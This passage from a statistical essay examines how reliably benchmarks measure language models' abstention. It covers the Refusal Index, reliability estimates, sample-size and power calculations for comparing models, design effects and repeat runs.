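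About one in 20 such benchmarks would contain none. The estimated correlation would then be 1, the highest possible value, for a model whose true correlation is 0.26. Brown and Benedetti recommend counting an empty group as half a question and adjusting the other counts to keep the totals the same. In one of their examples, with a true correlation of 0 and a sample size of 100, this correction changed the average estimate from −0.25 to 0.02, but it can't replace the information missing from the empty group.

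### The same problem without the normal model

None of this is peculiar to the Refusal Index. A simpler way to describe the link is to subtract the error rate of the answered questions from that of the declined ones. In the example, these rates are 50% and 70%, so the difference is 20 percentage points. No hidden scores or thresholds are involved. The standard error is

√(0.7 × 0.3/100 + 0.5 × 0.5/900)

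which is 4.9 points. The error is about a quarter of the difference, just as the index's error is about a quarter of the index. Reducing it to a tenth would take about 5,900 questions, which is only slightly fewer than the index needs.

The first term in the formula comes from the declined questions and makes up 88% of the total. Doubling the number of answered questions to 1,800 would reduce the standard error only from 4.9 to 4.7 points. Doubling the number of declined questions to 200 would reduce it to 3.6.

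Two other measures also have standard errors of about a quarter of their value. If we count declining a question as a hit when the forced answer is wrong and as a false alarm when it is right, *d*′ is 0.43 with a standard error of 0.11. The odds of being wrong are 2.33 times as high for declined questions as for answered ones, and the logarithm of that ratio is 0.85 with a standard error of 0.23.

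According to Stata, all the usual measures of association in a two-by-two table are essentially equivalent, because only one number can vary once the row and column totals are fixed. Choosing a different measure therefore changes the scale but adds no information about the link between declining and being wrong.

The logarithm of the odds ratio also shows clearly why the smallest group matters most. Its variance is one divided by each of the four counts, added up:

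1/70 + 1/30 + 1/450 + 1/450

The 30 false abstentions supply 64% of this sum, close to their share for the Refusal Index.

The claim that abstention is a weak signal therefore holds for the link between declining and being wrong, however we measure that link. But the abstention rate itself, which is 10% in the example, has a standard error of only 0.9 points.

### Repeated sampling and AUROC

A single run shows only whether the model declined a question, so a question it would nearly always answer can look the same as one it would decline half the time. Running each question many times shows how often the model declines it, which gives a score for the link that doesn't depend on the normal model.

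Pan and colleagues asked each question 100 times and calculated the share of runs in which the model gave an answer. They used a measure called AUROC to test how well these shares separate the questions the model got right from those it got wrong. If we pick one question of each kind at random, AUROC is the chance that the model answered the one it got right in more runs, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 means no link, and 1 means the model answered every question it got right in more runs than any question it got wrong.

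Across the models tested, the Refusal Index had a correlation of 0.85 with this AUROC, higher than any other score compared. This supports the index, because the AUROC doesn't involve hidden normal scores. But the correlation shows only that the two measures rank models similarly, so the index's value for any particular model could still be wrong.

AUROC is informative only with repeated runs. In the example, AUROC computed from the yes-or-no decisions would be only 0.54, because the model answered both questions in most pairs and those pairs count as ties. With 100 runs, many of the ties would disappear. The model would often decline some of the 900 questions it answered the first time, and those questions would add information about the link.

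The extra runs can reduce the number of questions needed, but not indefinitely. If they measured the model's inclination to decline each question exactly, the variance of *ρ* when there is no link would fall from 4.6/*n* to 1.6/*n* for the example's rates, so about a third as many questions would give the same precision. The saving would probably be smaller in practice, because a model may answer many questions in all 100 runs, and those questions would remain tied.

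Repeated sampling takes many more responses than two passes. If the model declines 100 of 1,000 questions, two passes take 1,100 responses, while 100 runs take 100,000. Even with a third as many questions, repeated sampling would need about 30 times as many responses as two passes. It makes sense mainly when questions are scarce and the model is cheap to run.

Researchers can also calculate AUROC from a model's confidence in its answers. This takes less computation than sampling, but a high score shows only that the model could decline the right questions, not that it does. Kumaran and colleagues estimated GPT-4o's confidence from the probabilities it assigned to the answer options and got an AUROC of 0.90, so the model had a good internal signal of which answers were likely to be right. Yet when they allowed it to decline, it could apparently have answered about 60% of the questions it declined.

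## How much less stable abstention scores are in published results

Pan and colleagues tested the Refusal Index on smaller question sets. They found that it needed only about 25% more questions than accuracy when answering or the F-score did to reach a coefficient of variation of 0.1. But the confidence intervals in the same paper suggest a much larger difference for most models.

### The subset test

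Pan and colleagues drew 50 random subsets of their evaluation questions at each of several sizes, from 50 questions to 2,000, and calculated the scores on every subset. They measured stability at each size by the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the 50 results divided by their average. The index was less stable than other scores on small sets but about as stable on larger ones. For example, if the F-score needed 800 questions, the index would need about 1,000.

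The 25% comparison leaves out the correct-answer rate, which is the score the "weak signal" claim is about. The index would probably have looked better against that score, because the correct-answer rate's coefficient of variation is always at least as high as that of accuracy when answering.

The finding that the scores become comparable on larger sets is weak evidence that they are equally stable, because every score's coefficient of variation is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of questions. Two scores with coefficients of 0.4 and 0.1 on 100 questions would have coefficients of 0.08 and 0.02 on 2,500. These look much closer on a graph, but the first score still needs 16 times as many questions as the second for the same precision.

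The subsets also probably overlapped. Pan and colleagues don't say whether they drew questions with replacement, but "subset" suggests that no question appeared twice in the same one. SimpleQA has 4,326 questions, so two random subsets of 2,000 would share about 925 of them. Their scores would differ less than scores on two new sets of questions.

The usual correction for this is to multiply the standard error by √(1 − *n*/*N*), where *n* is the number of questions sampled and *N* is the number in the pool. *OmniCoT* (2026) checked 348 questions from a benchmark of 20,560 and ignores the correction because the sample is less than 5% of the pool. For SimpleQA, 5% is about 216 questions. With subsets of 2,000 SimpleQA questions, the measured spread would be about 27% too small.

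The overlap also affects the 25% figure, because it lowers the apparent number of questions needed more for the score that needs more. If the F-score appeared to need 800 questions and the index 1,000, they would need about 980 and 1,300 entirely new questions, a difference of about a third. With a pool of only 2,000 questions, they would need about 1,330 and 2,000, a difference of half.

Estimating the spread from only 50 subsets also gives the standard deviation an error of about 10%, which becomes about 20% in the number of questions required. Looking at many subset sizes together would reduce this error, but a 25% difference is still not much larger than the test's noise.

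### What the published confidence intervals imply

Pan and colleagues also published SimpleQA scores with 95% confidence intervals for 16 models. The table below shows six, including models at both ends of the index's range. The last column, calculated from the intervals, shows how many times as many questions the index would need to match the coefficient of variation of accuracy when answering.

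| Model | Correct-answer rate | Accuracy when answering | Refusal Index | Times as many questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.02 [0.02, 0.03] | 0.37 [0.29, 0.45] | 0.52 [0.41, 0.63] | 1 |
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 | 0.16 [0.14, 0.17] | 0.32 [0.29, 0.35] | 0.42 [0.36, 0.49] | 3 |
| GLM-4.5 | 0.06 [0.05, 0.08] | 0.31 [0.26, 0.35] | 0.30 [0.22, 0.37] | 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.19 [0.17, 0.20] | 0.32 [0.29, 0.35] | 0.30 [0.23, 0.36] | 5 |
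| GLM-4.5-Air | 0.05 [0.04, 0.06] | 0.17 [0.14, 0.20] | 0.15 [0.06, 0.23] | 10 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.08 [0.07, 0.09] | 0.14 [0.12, 0.16] | 0.12 [0.03, 0.20] | 25 |

A 25% difference is too low as a general rule. It would appear in the last column as 1.25, and only Claude 3.5 Haiku is near that. Haiku declined 93% of the questions, so its accuracy when answering is unusually imprecise. The ratios are rough because the published figures have only two decimals, but rounding can't bring any of the other five below 1.5. The subset test may have used a model or a prompt that led to few attempts, which could explain its lower figure.

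The multiple should normally be somewhat smaller when the index is compared with the correct-answer rate, but it can still be large. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 has a correct-answer rate of 0.34 (interval 0.32 to 0.37) and an index of 0.28 (interval 0.19 to 0.37). Its coefficient of variation is about 0.04 for the correct-answer rate and 0.16 for the index, so the index would need about 19 times as many questions to reach the same relative precision. Because of rounding, the true multiple could be anywhere from about 12 to 33.

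For Claude 3.5 Haiku, the order reverses. Its coefficient of variation is about 0.13 for the correct-answer rate and 0.11 for the index. The correct-answer rate has the larger coefficient only because the model got just 2% of the questions right. The rate's standard error is small, about a quarter of a percentage point, but dividing it by 0.02 gives a large number.

The index has a similar problem. Across these seven models, its standard error ranges only from 0.033 to 0.056, but its coefficient of variation ranges from 0.08 to 0.36. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite has the largest coefficient mainly because its index is low. The coefficient of variation doesn't measure whether the errors are small compared with the differences between models, which is what matters when comparing them.

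### How well each score separates the models

Reliability does measure it. It is the share of the variance between models' scores that comes from real differences:

reliability = real variance / (real variance + error variance)

A reliability of 0.9 means that a tenth of the observed variance is sampling error. It is also the expected correlation between the same models' scores on two different benchmarks of the same kind and size.

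*Signal and Noise* (2025) applies a similar idea to the benchmarks developers use while training models. It defines signal as a benchmark's ability to separate better models from worse ones, and noise as the random variation in scores between training steps. Benchmarks with a higher signal-to-noise ratio were more reliable for making decisions from small-scale experiments.

Pan and colleagues don't report reliability, but it can be roughly estimated from their SimpleQA results. For GPT-4.1 and the six models in the table, the index has an observed variance of 0.0197. The average squared standard error, calculated from the interval widths, is 0.0018. Sampling error therefore accounts for about 9% of the variance, and the reliability is 0.91. With 15 of the 16 models, it is about 0.90. The excluded model, Gemma-3-12B, has a published interval that doesn't contain its own estimate, which suggests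 a misprint.

It probably took between 2,000 and 4,300 questions to reach 0.90. DeepSeek-V3 declined 50% of the questions, with an interval of 48% to 53%. Using 2,000 questions would give an interval about 4.4 points wide, which fits the published figures after rounding, while using all 4,326 would give one only 3 points wide. The default in Pan and colleagues' code is also 2,000.

The correct-answer rate needs far fewer questions. Its real variance across the same seven models is 0.0124, and its error variance is about 0.10 divided by the number of questions. Reliability reaches 0.90 when the error variance is a ninth of the real variance, which takes about 74 questions. For the 15 models, the correct-answer rate needs about 70 questions and the abstention rate only about 30.

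The next table extends these results to other benchmark sizes. The index has a range because of the uncertainty about the number of questions.

| Questions | Abstention rate | Correct-answer rate | Refusal Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.94 | 0.87 | 0.09 to 0.18 |
| 100 | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.17 to 0.31 |
| 500 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.51 to 0.69 |
| 1,000 | above 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.68 to 0.82 |
| 2,000 | above 0.99 | above 0.99 | 0.81 to 0.90 |

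On 100 questions, the abstention rate would separate these models almost perfectly, while most of the differences in their index scores would be sampling error. The index needs roughly 30 to 60 times as many questions to be as reliable as the correct-answer rate. The abstention rate is the most reliable because models differ so much in how often they decline, from 41% to 93% among the six models in the first table.

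These numbers apply only to groups of models like this one, which dates from 2024 and 2025 and varies widely in ability. If the real differences between models were half as large, every score would need four times as many questions. The four models in the earlier AA-Omniscience table have correct-answer rates from 48% to 68%, and for them that score would need about 270 questions instead of 70.

With only fifteen models, the estimated variance between models also has an error of nearly 40%, so the correct-answer rate could easily need 50 or 100 questions. The calculation treats each model's sampling error as independent, although all the models answered the same questions. An unusually hard set of questions would lower most models' correct-answer rates together, without changing the differences between them as much. This probably makes the correct-answer rate somewhat more reliable than the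 table shows. None of these problems is large enough to eliminate a gap of 30 times or more.

### Whether the index ranks models consistently

Pan and colleagues argue that the index measures something the other scores miss, and their case doesn't depend on it being as precise as those scores. They support the argument by comparing how models rank in eight settings. Four are SimpleQA with different prompts, and one is PreciseWikiQA, a set of questions drawn from Wikipedia. The other three come from FaithEval, which gives the model a text that lacks the answer, contains conflicting answers or supports a false statement.

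Kendall's *W* measures how well several rankings agree, from close to 0 if they have nothing in common to 1 if they are identical. Rankings by the index agree much less than rankings by the simple rates, with a *W* of 0.47 against 0.87 for the correct-answer rate. With eight settings, this means the average rank correlation between two settings is about 0.39 for the index and 0.85 for the correct-answer rate.

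But a score can rank models consistently just because it follows their accuracy, which is itself very consistent. *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (2026) shows how differences in accuracy can distort comparisons of calibration, which is how well a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. Two models can have the same pattern of confidence on their right answers, and the same pattern on their wrong ones, and still get different calibration scores because one is right more often.

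Pan and colleagues therefore tried to remove the influence of the correct-answer rate and the abstention rate. For each model, they used isotonic regression, which fits a curve that can only rise or only fall, to predict a score from one or both of the rates. They then ranked the models by the difference between their actual and predicted scores. The table shows the resulting values of Kendall's *W*.

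| Score | Original | Correct-answer rate removed | Abstention rate removed | Both removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct-answer rate | 0.87 | 0.00 | 0.48 | 0.39 |
| Abstention rate | 0.86 | 0.44 | 0.00 | 0.30 |
| Accuracy when answering | 0.69 | 0.63 | 0.40 | 0.37 |
| F-score | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.48 | 0.39 |
| Refusal Index | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.49 |

With both rates removed, the index ranks models more consistently than any other score. The F-score's consistency drops from 0.90 to 0.39, so most of it came from the two rates. The index also ranks the same model first more often, although the top model still changes between settings.

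This is modest support. Accuracy when answering is more consistent than the index when only the correct-answer rate is removed. The correct-answer rate and the F-score are more consistent than the index when only the abstention rate is removed.

The comparison of 0.49 with 0.39 is also less meaningful than it looks. Removing the correct-answer rate alone leaves nothing of it, so removing both rates should leave nothing either. The 0.39 probably comes from small imperfections in the fit, which makes it more useful as a rough baseline for a score with no information left, and the index is only 0.10 above it. Pan and colleagues' results on the four additional benchmarks cover five models, and with so few, chance alone typically moves *W* by about 0.08.

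The paper gives 0.25 as the value for random rankings. Four unrelated rankings would average 0.25, but eight would average 0.125, so it's unclear how many settings each figure covers.

The index's low original value of 0.47 doesn't prove that it is noisy, either. *DISCERN* (2026), which compares AI agents on scientific research tasks, warns that low agreement between rankings can come from measurement noise, but also from ties or from events too rare to rank models by. Models' abilities may also truly differ from task to task. Llama-3.1-70B had the highest index of the five models (0.70) when the text supported a false statement, but the lowest (0.17) when the text contained conflicting answers. Mistral Large had the lowest in the first case (0.38) and the highest in the second (0.34).

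The first of those gaps is much too large to be sampling error on about 1,000 questions, so at least part of the disagreement between rankings would remain on a much larger benchmark.

### Evidence from newer models

Nobody appears to have repeated the subset test or calculated the Refusal Index on models released in 2026. The closest work measures the same link in other ways.

In *I-CALM*, Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) also forced models to answer the questions they had declined. They used PopQA, a benchmark about lesser-known facts, and summarized the link between declining and being wrong with "abstention informedness". This is the share a model declines of the questions it would get wrong, minus the share it declines of those it would get right.

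When told to say "I don't know" if uncertain, OpenAI's GPT-5 mini declined to answer 88% of the questions it would have got wrong and 53% of those it would have got right, for a score of 0.345. Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite declined 47% and 16% respectively, for a score of 0.306.

These results convert to a Refusal Index of about 0.58 for GPT-5 mini and 0.50 for Gemini. Both are near or above the top of the range that Pan and colleagues found on SimpleQA, but the comparison is uncertain because the questions differ.

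At the same published rates, informedness would take about 610 questions for GPT-5 mini and 870 for Gemini to reach a coefficient of variation of 0.1. Accuracy when answering would take about 100 and 70, so informedness would take 6 and 13 times as many, again well above 25% more. The correct-answer rate would take about 340 and 110, so informedness would take about 2 and 8 times as many.

Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) compare reliability directly in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, though not on factual questions. They asked 44 open models whether using a tool was wise in a given situation, such as running a humidifier in a very dry room. They estimated each model's sensitivity, or how well it separates helpful actions from unhelpful ones, and its criterion, or how readily it answers yes.

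Dong and colleagues then split the questions in half and checked how well the two halves agreed. The reliability was 0.959 for sensitivity and 0.991 for the criterion, or 0.906 and 0.973 when they split the questions by cluster. Both are high, but sensitivity would need about four or five times as many questions to be as reliable as the criterion. Sensitivity is also less reliable than the criterion for factual questions, but the gap is smaller here, perhaps because these questions have graded evidence for each answer and the correct answer to half of them is yes.

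*AgentAbstain* provides some evidence on a different source of noise, the variation between runs of the same tasks. In two runs of Gemini 3 Flash on 250 pairs of tasks, the result changed for 8.0% of the tasks the agent should have declined, but only 2.4% of those it should have carried out.

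## Working out how many questions are needed

How many questions a benchmark needs depends on which score it reports and what someone will decide with that score. The calculation has five steps:

1. Name the score and the decision.
2. Choose a margin of error, or the smallest difference between models worth detecting.
3. Estimate the rates that go into the formula from a pilot or from published results.
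4. Calculate the number of questions, *n*.
5. Increase *n* if some questions are related or if there will be several comparisons.

### Choosing the decision and the difference

A hospital that wants to know how often a model gives false answers needs a precise score for that model. If it is choosing between two models, it needs to know which is better, and the exact scores matter less. A company that replaces a model with a cheaper version may only want to show that the two are about equally good. Finding no difference on a small benchmark doesn't show this, and the number of questions needed to show it must be calculated separately. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) warns against confusing that number with the number needed to detect a difference.

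The size of the difference the benchmark must detect usually matters most, because halving it quadruples the number of questions. That size should depend on the decision the benchmark will inform rather than on the gap seen in a pilot. If a gap of less than 3 points wouldn't change which model the hospital buys, the benchmark doesn't need to detect a gap of 1 point. The gap in a small pilot is also unreliable, and if it overestimates the true gap, the planned benchmark will have too few questions.

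### Questions needed for a single score

For a share of all questions *p* and a 95% margin *M*, which is 1.96 standard errors, rearranging the standard-error formula gives

*n* = *p*(1 − *p*)(1.96/*M*)²

Measuring a correct-answer rate of 60% to within 3 points takes about 1,020 questions, and measuring an abstention rate of 13% to the same margin takes about 480. Without a pilot to estimate the rate, 1,070 questions are enough for either score, because the formula gives its highest value when *p* is 50%.

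If a score leaves out some questions, the formula gives only the number it includes, so we divide by the share included to get the total. Measuring a hallucination rate of 67.5% takes about 940 questions that the model doesn't answer correctly. If the model gets 60% of all questions right, the benchmark needs about 2,340 questions in total. With 90% right and a hallucination rate of 70%, it needs about 8,960.

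The hallucination rate therefore has no safe number like 1,070. A benchmark designer has to guess how accurate future models will be.

### Comparing two models on the same questions

Using the same questions for both models allows a paired analysis, which subtracts one model's points from the other's on each question, then calculates the average and standard error of those differences. This cancels out much of the effect of an unusually hard or easy set.

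In *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, Kotawala (2026) made 40 comparisons between small open models on four benchmarks and found that a paired analysis typically needed less than half as many questions as an unpaired one.

A comparison can go wrong in two ways. It can report a difference between models that are really equal, and the usual significance level of 5% limits how often that happens. It can also miss a real difference. **Power** is the chance of detecting a real difference of a given size, and the usual target is 80%. With these two values, the sample-size formula in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* becomes

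*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × *V*/*D*² = 7.85*V*/*D*²

where *D* is the smallest difference worth detecting and *V* is the variance of the differences on individual questions. The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the power. Raising the power to 90% takes about a third more questions.

A difference smaller than *D* can be significant, as *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026) points out. A benchmark planned for a difference of 3 points would still detect a true difference of 2.1 points about half the time.

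*Adding Error Bars to Evals* gives an example with a *D* of 3 points. In the example, a question's score is the probability that a model assigns to the correct answer. The paper assumes that these probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and that the two models' scores have a correlation of 0.5. With *V* set to 1/9, the formula gives 969 questions, and the paper concludes that new benchmarks should have at least 1,000.

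The example contains an error. Each model's scores have a variance of 1/12, so with a correlation of 0.5, *V* is 1/12 + 1/12 − 2 × 0.5 × 1/12 = 1/12, not 1/9. The answer should be about 730 questions. The published figure of 969 would be right for a correlation of one third.

A bigger problem is that most factual benchmarks grade one answer per question as right or wrong instead of using probabilities, which adds the randomness of that single answer to the score. Under the same assumptions, *V* rises to 5/12 and *n* to about 3,630, so 1,000 questions would be far too few to detect a 3-point difference reliably.

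The formula itself works well on real data. Kotawala took three pairs of models whose accuracies differed by 6 to 10 points and repeatedly drew samples of the recommended size. The test detected the difference in 80% to 83% of the samples, against a target of 80%.

Standard sample-size calculators need more care because many assume two separate groups. In Kotawala's example, with accuracies of 65% and 60%, the correct number of questions is 1,028, but applying the usual correction for pairing to the output of G\*Power or R's pwr package gives only 515.

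### Comparing abstention rates

For abstention rates, the difference between two models is 1 or −1 on a question that only one of them declines, and 0 on all the others. If *d* is the share of questions that only one model declines, the average squared difference is *d*, and *V* is *d* − *D*². The formula becomes

*n* = 7.85(*d* − *D*²)/*D*²

Detecting a difference of 3 points takes about 860 questions if *d* is 10%, and about 1,740 if *d* is 20%.

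With 860 questions and a *d* of 10%, the models differ on 86 questions, with one declining and the other answering. If the difference is 3 points, one model declines 56 of these and the other declines the remaining 30. McNemar's test, the standard one for such data, leaves out the 774 questions on which the models agree and divides the gap of 26 by the square root of 86. The result is 2.8, well above the 1.96 needed for significance.

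*d* depends on how much the two models' abstentions overlap, as well as on their abstention rates. Two models that each decline 13% of the questions might decline nearly the same ones, which would make *d* very small. If their choices were unrelated, *d* would be about 23%, and detecting a 3-point difference would take nearly 2,000 questions.

A small pilot gives only a rough estimate of *d*. If exactly one of the two models declines on 10 of 100 pilot questions, the true *d* could plausibly be anywhere from 5% to 18%, so the benchmark could need between 430 and 1,560 questions. Planning for the upper end is safer.

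Showing that two abstention rates are within 3 points of each other takes about 950 questions if *d* is 10% and the true rates are identical, and more if the true rates differ. Here too, the number depends more on disagreement than on difficulty. In *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, showing that a compressed model's accuracy was within 2 points of the original's took 2,164 questions on the benchmark MMLU but only 749 on GPQA, which is harder.

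For correct-answer rates, *V* can be estimated from accuracy. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, found in data on more than 100,000 pairs of models that *V* was usually close to *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the accuracy of one of the two models. For models that are right about 60% of the time, *V* would be 0.24, and detecting a 3-point difference would take about 2,090 questions.

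If the rule also held for abstention, two models that decline about 13% of the questions would need about 990. But Wang's data cover only correctness, and nobody appears to have tested the rule on abstention.

The rule may not carry over to abstentions. Wang explains the pattern by assuming that both models have the same chance of getting any question right, which is plausible for models of similar ability. But whether they decline the same questions also depends on how their developers trained them to handle doubt. Even for correct answers, the rule fails on multiple-choice benchmarks when models do little better than guessing.

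### Comparing hallucination rates and Refusal Indices

Two models' hallucination rates come from partly different questions, because each model gets different ones right. A paired analysis is still possible if every question has a value that reflects its effect on the rate. For a model with correct-answer rate *c* and hallucination rate *H*, these values are:

- 0 for a correct answer
- (1 − *H*)/(1 − *c*) for a wrong answer
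- −*H*/(1 − *c*) for a declined question

Subtracting one model's values from the other's on each question gives the differences, and their variance is *V*.

Without question-level data, we can treat the two models' errors as independent and add their variances, which usually overestimates the number of questions needed. For two models with accuracies of about 60% and hallucination rates of about 67.5%, detecting a 3-point difference in hallucination rate takes about 9,570 questions. With accuracies of 90% and hallucination rates of 70%, it takes about 36,600.

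With the 3,000 questions of AA-Omniscience v1.1, two models similar to Claude Fable 5.1 would have to differ by about 6 points in hallucination rate for an 80% chance of detecting the difference, or by somewhat less if the analysis pairs their answers by question.

The Refusal Index needs even more questions. In the earlier worked example, the index was 0.25 with a standard error of 0.063 on 1,000 questions. If two models both have that standard error and their errors are independent, detecting a difference of 0.10 between them takes about 6,200 questions, and detecting a difference of 0.05 takes about 25,000. Both are more than the 4,326 questions in SimpleQA.

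Differences between models can be smaller than that. Pan and colleagues report scores for five models on PreciseWikiQA, and four of them lie between 0.48 and 0.54. With their 2,000 questions and the variance from the example, two models would have to differ by about 0.18 for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Detecting a difference of 0.02 with the same probability would take about 156,000 questions.

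Pairing may not help the index much. Most of its error comes from the questions a model declines, and two models' errors partly cancel only if the same questions raise or lower both indices together.

### Correcting for related questions

So far, every calculation has assumed that the questions are unrelated. If they come in groups, such as several questions about one document, *n* has to be multiplied by the **design effect**:

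1 + (*m* − 1)*g*

Here *m* is the number of questions per group, and *g* is the intraclass correlation, which measures how alike the results within a group are. If *g* is 0, the grouping doesn't matter. If *g* is 1, every question in a group has the same result, so a group gives no more information than one question.

In *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, Qiu (2026) measured the effect on GSM-Symbolic, a benchmark that makes many versions of a math problem from one template by changing details such as the numbers. When a set of 100 problems came from 100 different templates, a small math model's score had a standard error of 2.7 points. With only 10 templates, the standard error was 9.2 points, and the ordinary 95% confidence interval contained the true score only 51% of the time.

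The intraclass correlation was about 0.74, which gives a design effect of 7.7 for ten problems per template. The 100 problems therefore provided only as much information as about 13 unrelated ones. Writing more problems from the same templates would hardly have helped, since going from five per template to ten reduces the error by only about 2%.

The effect varies a lot between benchmarks. Allowing for shared passages tripled the standard error on DROP, so the same precision takes nine times as many questions. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* found that the standard error was 1.9 times as large on MGSM, which translates the same math problems into several languages, and 1.1 times as large on RACE-H, another reading benchmark.

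An abstention benchmark with four questions per document and an intraclass correlation of 0.2 would have a design effect of 1.6, so detecting a 3-point difference would take about 1,380 questions instead of 860. When comparing two models, *g* should describe the differences between their results, not either model's own results.

Qiu recommends a pilot with several questions from each of at least 15 sources. With only six sources, the predicted increase in error was sometimes 38% too low. An abstention benchmark needs its own estimate of the correlation, because the correlation depends on the model and the benchmark, and these results are all for correct answers.

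The right groups to correct for aren't always obvious. Kotawala treated the 14 subjects of the benchmark MMLU-Pro as groups, which raised the number of questions needed for one pair of models from 432 to 13,621, more than the benchmark has. That correction makes sense for predicting which model would do better on a new selection of subjects. If the subjects stay the same, as they do in MMLU-Pro, the smaller number is closer to the right one. Qiu's general rule is to group questions by whatever would change if someone built the benchmark again.

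### Results by topic and several comparisons

If a benchmark ranks models within each topic, every topic needs its own *n*. With a *d* of 20%, the 71 or so questions per topic in AA-Omniscience v1.1 are enough to detect a difference in abstention rate of about 14 points. Detecting 3 points would take 1,740 questions in each of the 42 topics, or about 73,000 in total.

Jackson and colleagues consider their 600 public questions, about 14 per topic, enough to indicate overall performance, but warn against using them for results by domain or topic. Similarly, *PolyRoute* (2026), a benchmark in twelve languages, doesn't rank systems by language. With about 26 questions per language, two systems that disagree on a quarter of them would have to differ by 34 points to be told apart at a stricter significance level of 1%.

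A benchmark can still publish results for small subsets of questions if it doesn't draw conclusions from them. *Qistas* (2026), a protocol for testing the fairness of language models, runs significance tests only on results pooled across domains. For single domains, which have 30 to 40 pairs of items each, it gives a confidence interval instead, and it labels any subset with fewer than 25 pairs "insufficient sample". The power calculation also led *Qistas* to increase the pairs for testing refusals from 30 to 50, although even 50 can detect only strong asymmetries.

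Making many comparisons increases the chance that at least one will look significant by luck. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% significance level by the number of comparisons. To keep the same power, *n* has to be about 1.6 times as large with eight comparisons and, Kotawala calculates, 2.1 times as large with 40.

Checking the results repeatedly and stopping as soon as a difference looks significant causes the same problem. For MMLU-Pro, Kotawala found that a test that remains valid under constant checking needs about 2.2 times as many questions.

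### A sound analysis of a small benchmark

Wilcox, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers*, tested abstention with 194 multiple-choice questions drawn from Arctic research. They used only one finding from each paper, which avoids the most obvious source of related questions. Each question had two versions, one with the correct answer among the options and one with another wrong answer in its place. Both versions let the model abstain. Eight models answered each version three times.

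The main result for each model is how much its abstention rate rose when the correct answer was missing. This increase reflects the link between declining and being wrong more closely than the abstention rate alone, because it shows whether a model declines more often when every option except declining is wrong.

Each model gave 1,164 responses, six to each question. Wilcox and colleagues calculated confidence intervals with a bootstrap that drew whole questions and kept all six responses together, because treating the responses as independent would have made the scores look too precise.

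A permutation test then checked whether each model's increase could be due to chance. If removing the correct answer had no effect, abstention on each question would be as likely to rise as to fall. The test therefore repeatedly flips the direction of each question's change at random and counts how often the average change is at least as large as the one observed.

They also applied the Holm correction, which for eight models multiplies the smallest p-value by eight, the next by seven and so on. Five models had p-values below 0.05 before the correction, but only two did afterward: Claude Fable 5.1, whose abstention rate rose by 10.8 points, and ChatGPT Astra, whose rate rose by 11.1.

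The other six models may also have responded to the missing answer. Claude Opus 5's rate rose by 6.2 points, with a standard error of about 2.7, judging by the width of its confidence interval. With 194 questions and a correction for eight tests, a true increase would need to be about 10 points to have an 80% chance of being detected. Detecting a 5-point increase for this model would take about 740 questions.

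When a model rarely declines to answer, the results can contain little information about a change in its abstention rate. ChatGPT 5.6 Terra's rate, for example, rose from 0.0% to 1.5%. The bootstrap interval for the increase, 0.3 to 3.3 points, excludes zero, but the permutation test gave a p-value of 0.065. This would fit a change in behavior on only five questions, all in the same direction. With five such questions, the p-value can't fall below 0.0625, however many questions show no change. The permutation test is safer here because a bootstrap can be unreliable when so few questions affect the result.

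The abstention rates themselves were much easier to tell apart. They ranged from 0.0% to 63.0% when the correct answer was available, and the standard error of a rate measured on 194 questions is at most 3.6 percentage points.

### Sample sizes by score and purpose

The table assumes unrelated questions, a single comparison, a 5% significance level and 80% power. The third column gives the 95% margin of error for one model, or the difference to detect between two models with scores near the value shown. The net score has a margin of 6 points because its scale is twice as wide.

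The last column uses Wang's rule for the correct-answer rate. For the abstention rate, it assumes that only one model declines 10% to 20% of the questions. A dash means that a pilot is needed to estimate the gain from pairing.

| Score | Value | Margin or difference | One model | Two models, independent errors | Two models, same questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstention rate | 13% | 3 points | 480 | 1,970 | 860 to 1,740 |
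| Correct-answer rate | 60% | 3 points | 1,020 | 4,190 | 2,090 |
| Accuracy when answering | 69% | 3 points | 1,050 | 4,290 | – |
| F-score | 64% | 3 points | 980 | 4,020 | – |
| Net score | 33 | 6 points | 810 | 3,320 | – |
| Hallucination rate, 60% of questions correct | 67.5% | 3 points | 2,340 | 9,570 | – |
| Hallucination rate, 90% of questions correct | 70% | 3 points | 8,960 | 36,600 | – |
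| Refusal Index | 0.25 | 0.10 | 1,520 | 6,200 | – |
| Refusal Index | 0.25 | 0.05 | 6,100 | 25,000 | – |

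## Repeat runs, prompt wording and grading errors

The sample sizes in the last section apply when each model answers every question once. Repeating the questions can partly make up for having too few. But neither more questions nor more runs will correct for an unusual prompt or a grader that misclassifies abstentions.

### Question noise and answer noise

A score varies for two reasons. A different set of questions might have been easier or harder, which is question noise. A model may also decline a question in one run and answer it in the next, which is answer noise. With *n* questions and *K* runs of each, the standard error is

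√((question variance + answer variance/*K*)/*n*)

More questions reduce both kinds of noise, while more runs reduce only the second.

When a model declines a share *p* of all questions, the two variances add up to *p*(1 − *p*), so the usual single-run formula already includes answer noise. How much repeat runs help depends on the size of each variance. If two models each decline 20% of 1,000 questions in a single run, each score has a standard error of 1.3 points. Ten runs would reduce that error to 0.4 points for a model with a 20% chance of declining any question, but would not reduce it for a model that declines the same 200 questions every time.

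*Adding Error Bars to Evals* considers a case between these extremes, in which the chance of a correct answer is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across the questions. Two runs reduce the variance by a third and four runs by half, but more runs can never reduce it by more than two thirds. For two such models on 198 questions, going from one run to ten lowers the smallest difference that the benchmark can reliably detect from about 12.9 points to about 6.8. The paper gives 13.2 and 7.5 because it makes the same variance error as in its 969-question example.

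Detecting a 6.8-point difference with single runs would take about 710 responses per model, each to a different question, compared with 1,980 for ten runs of 198 questions. For a fixed number of responses, new questions are always at least as good as repeats.

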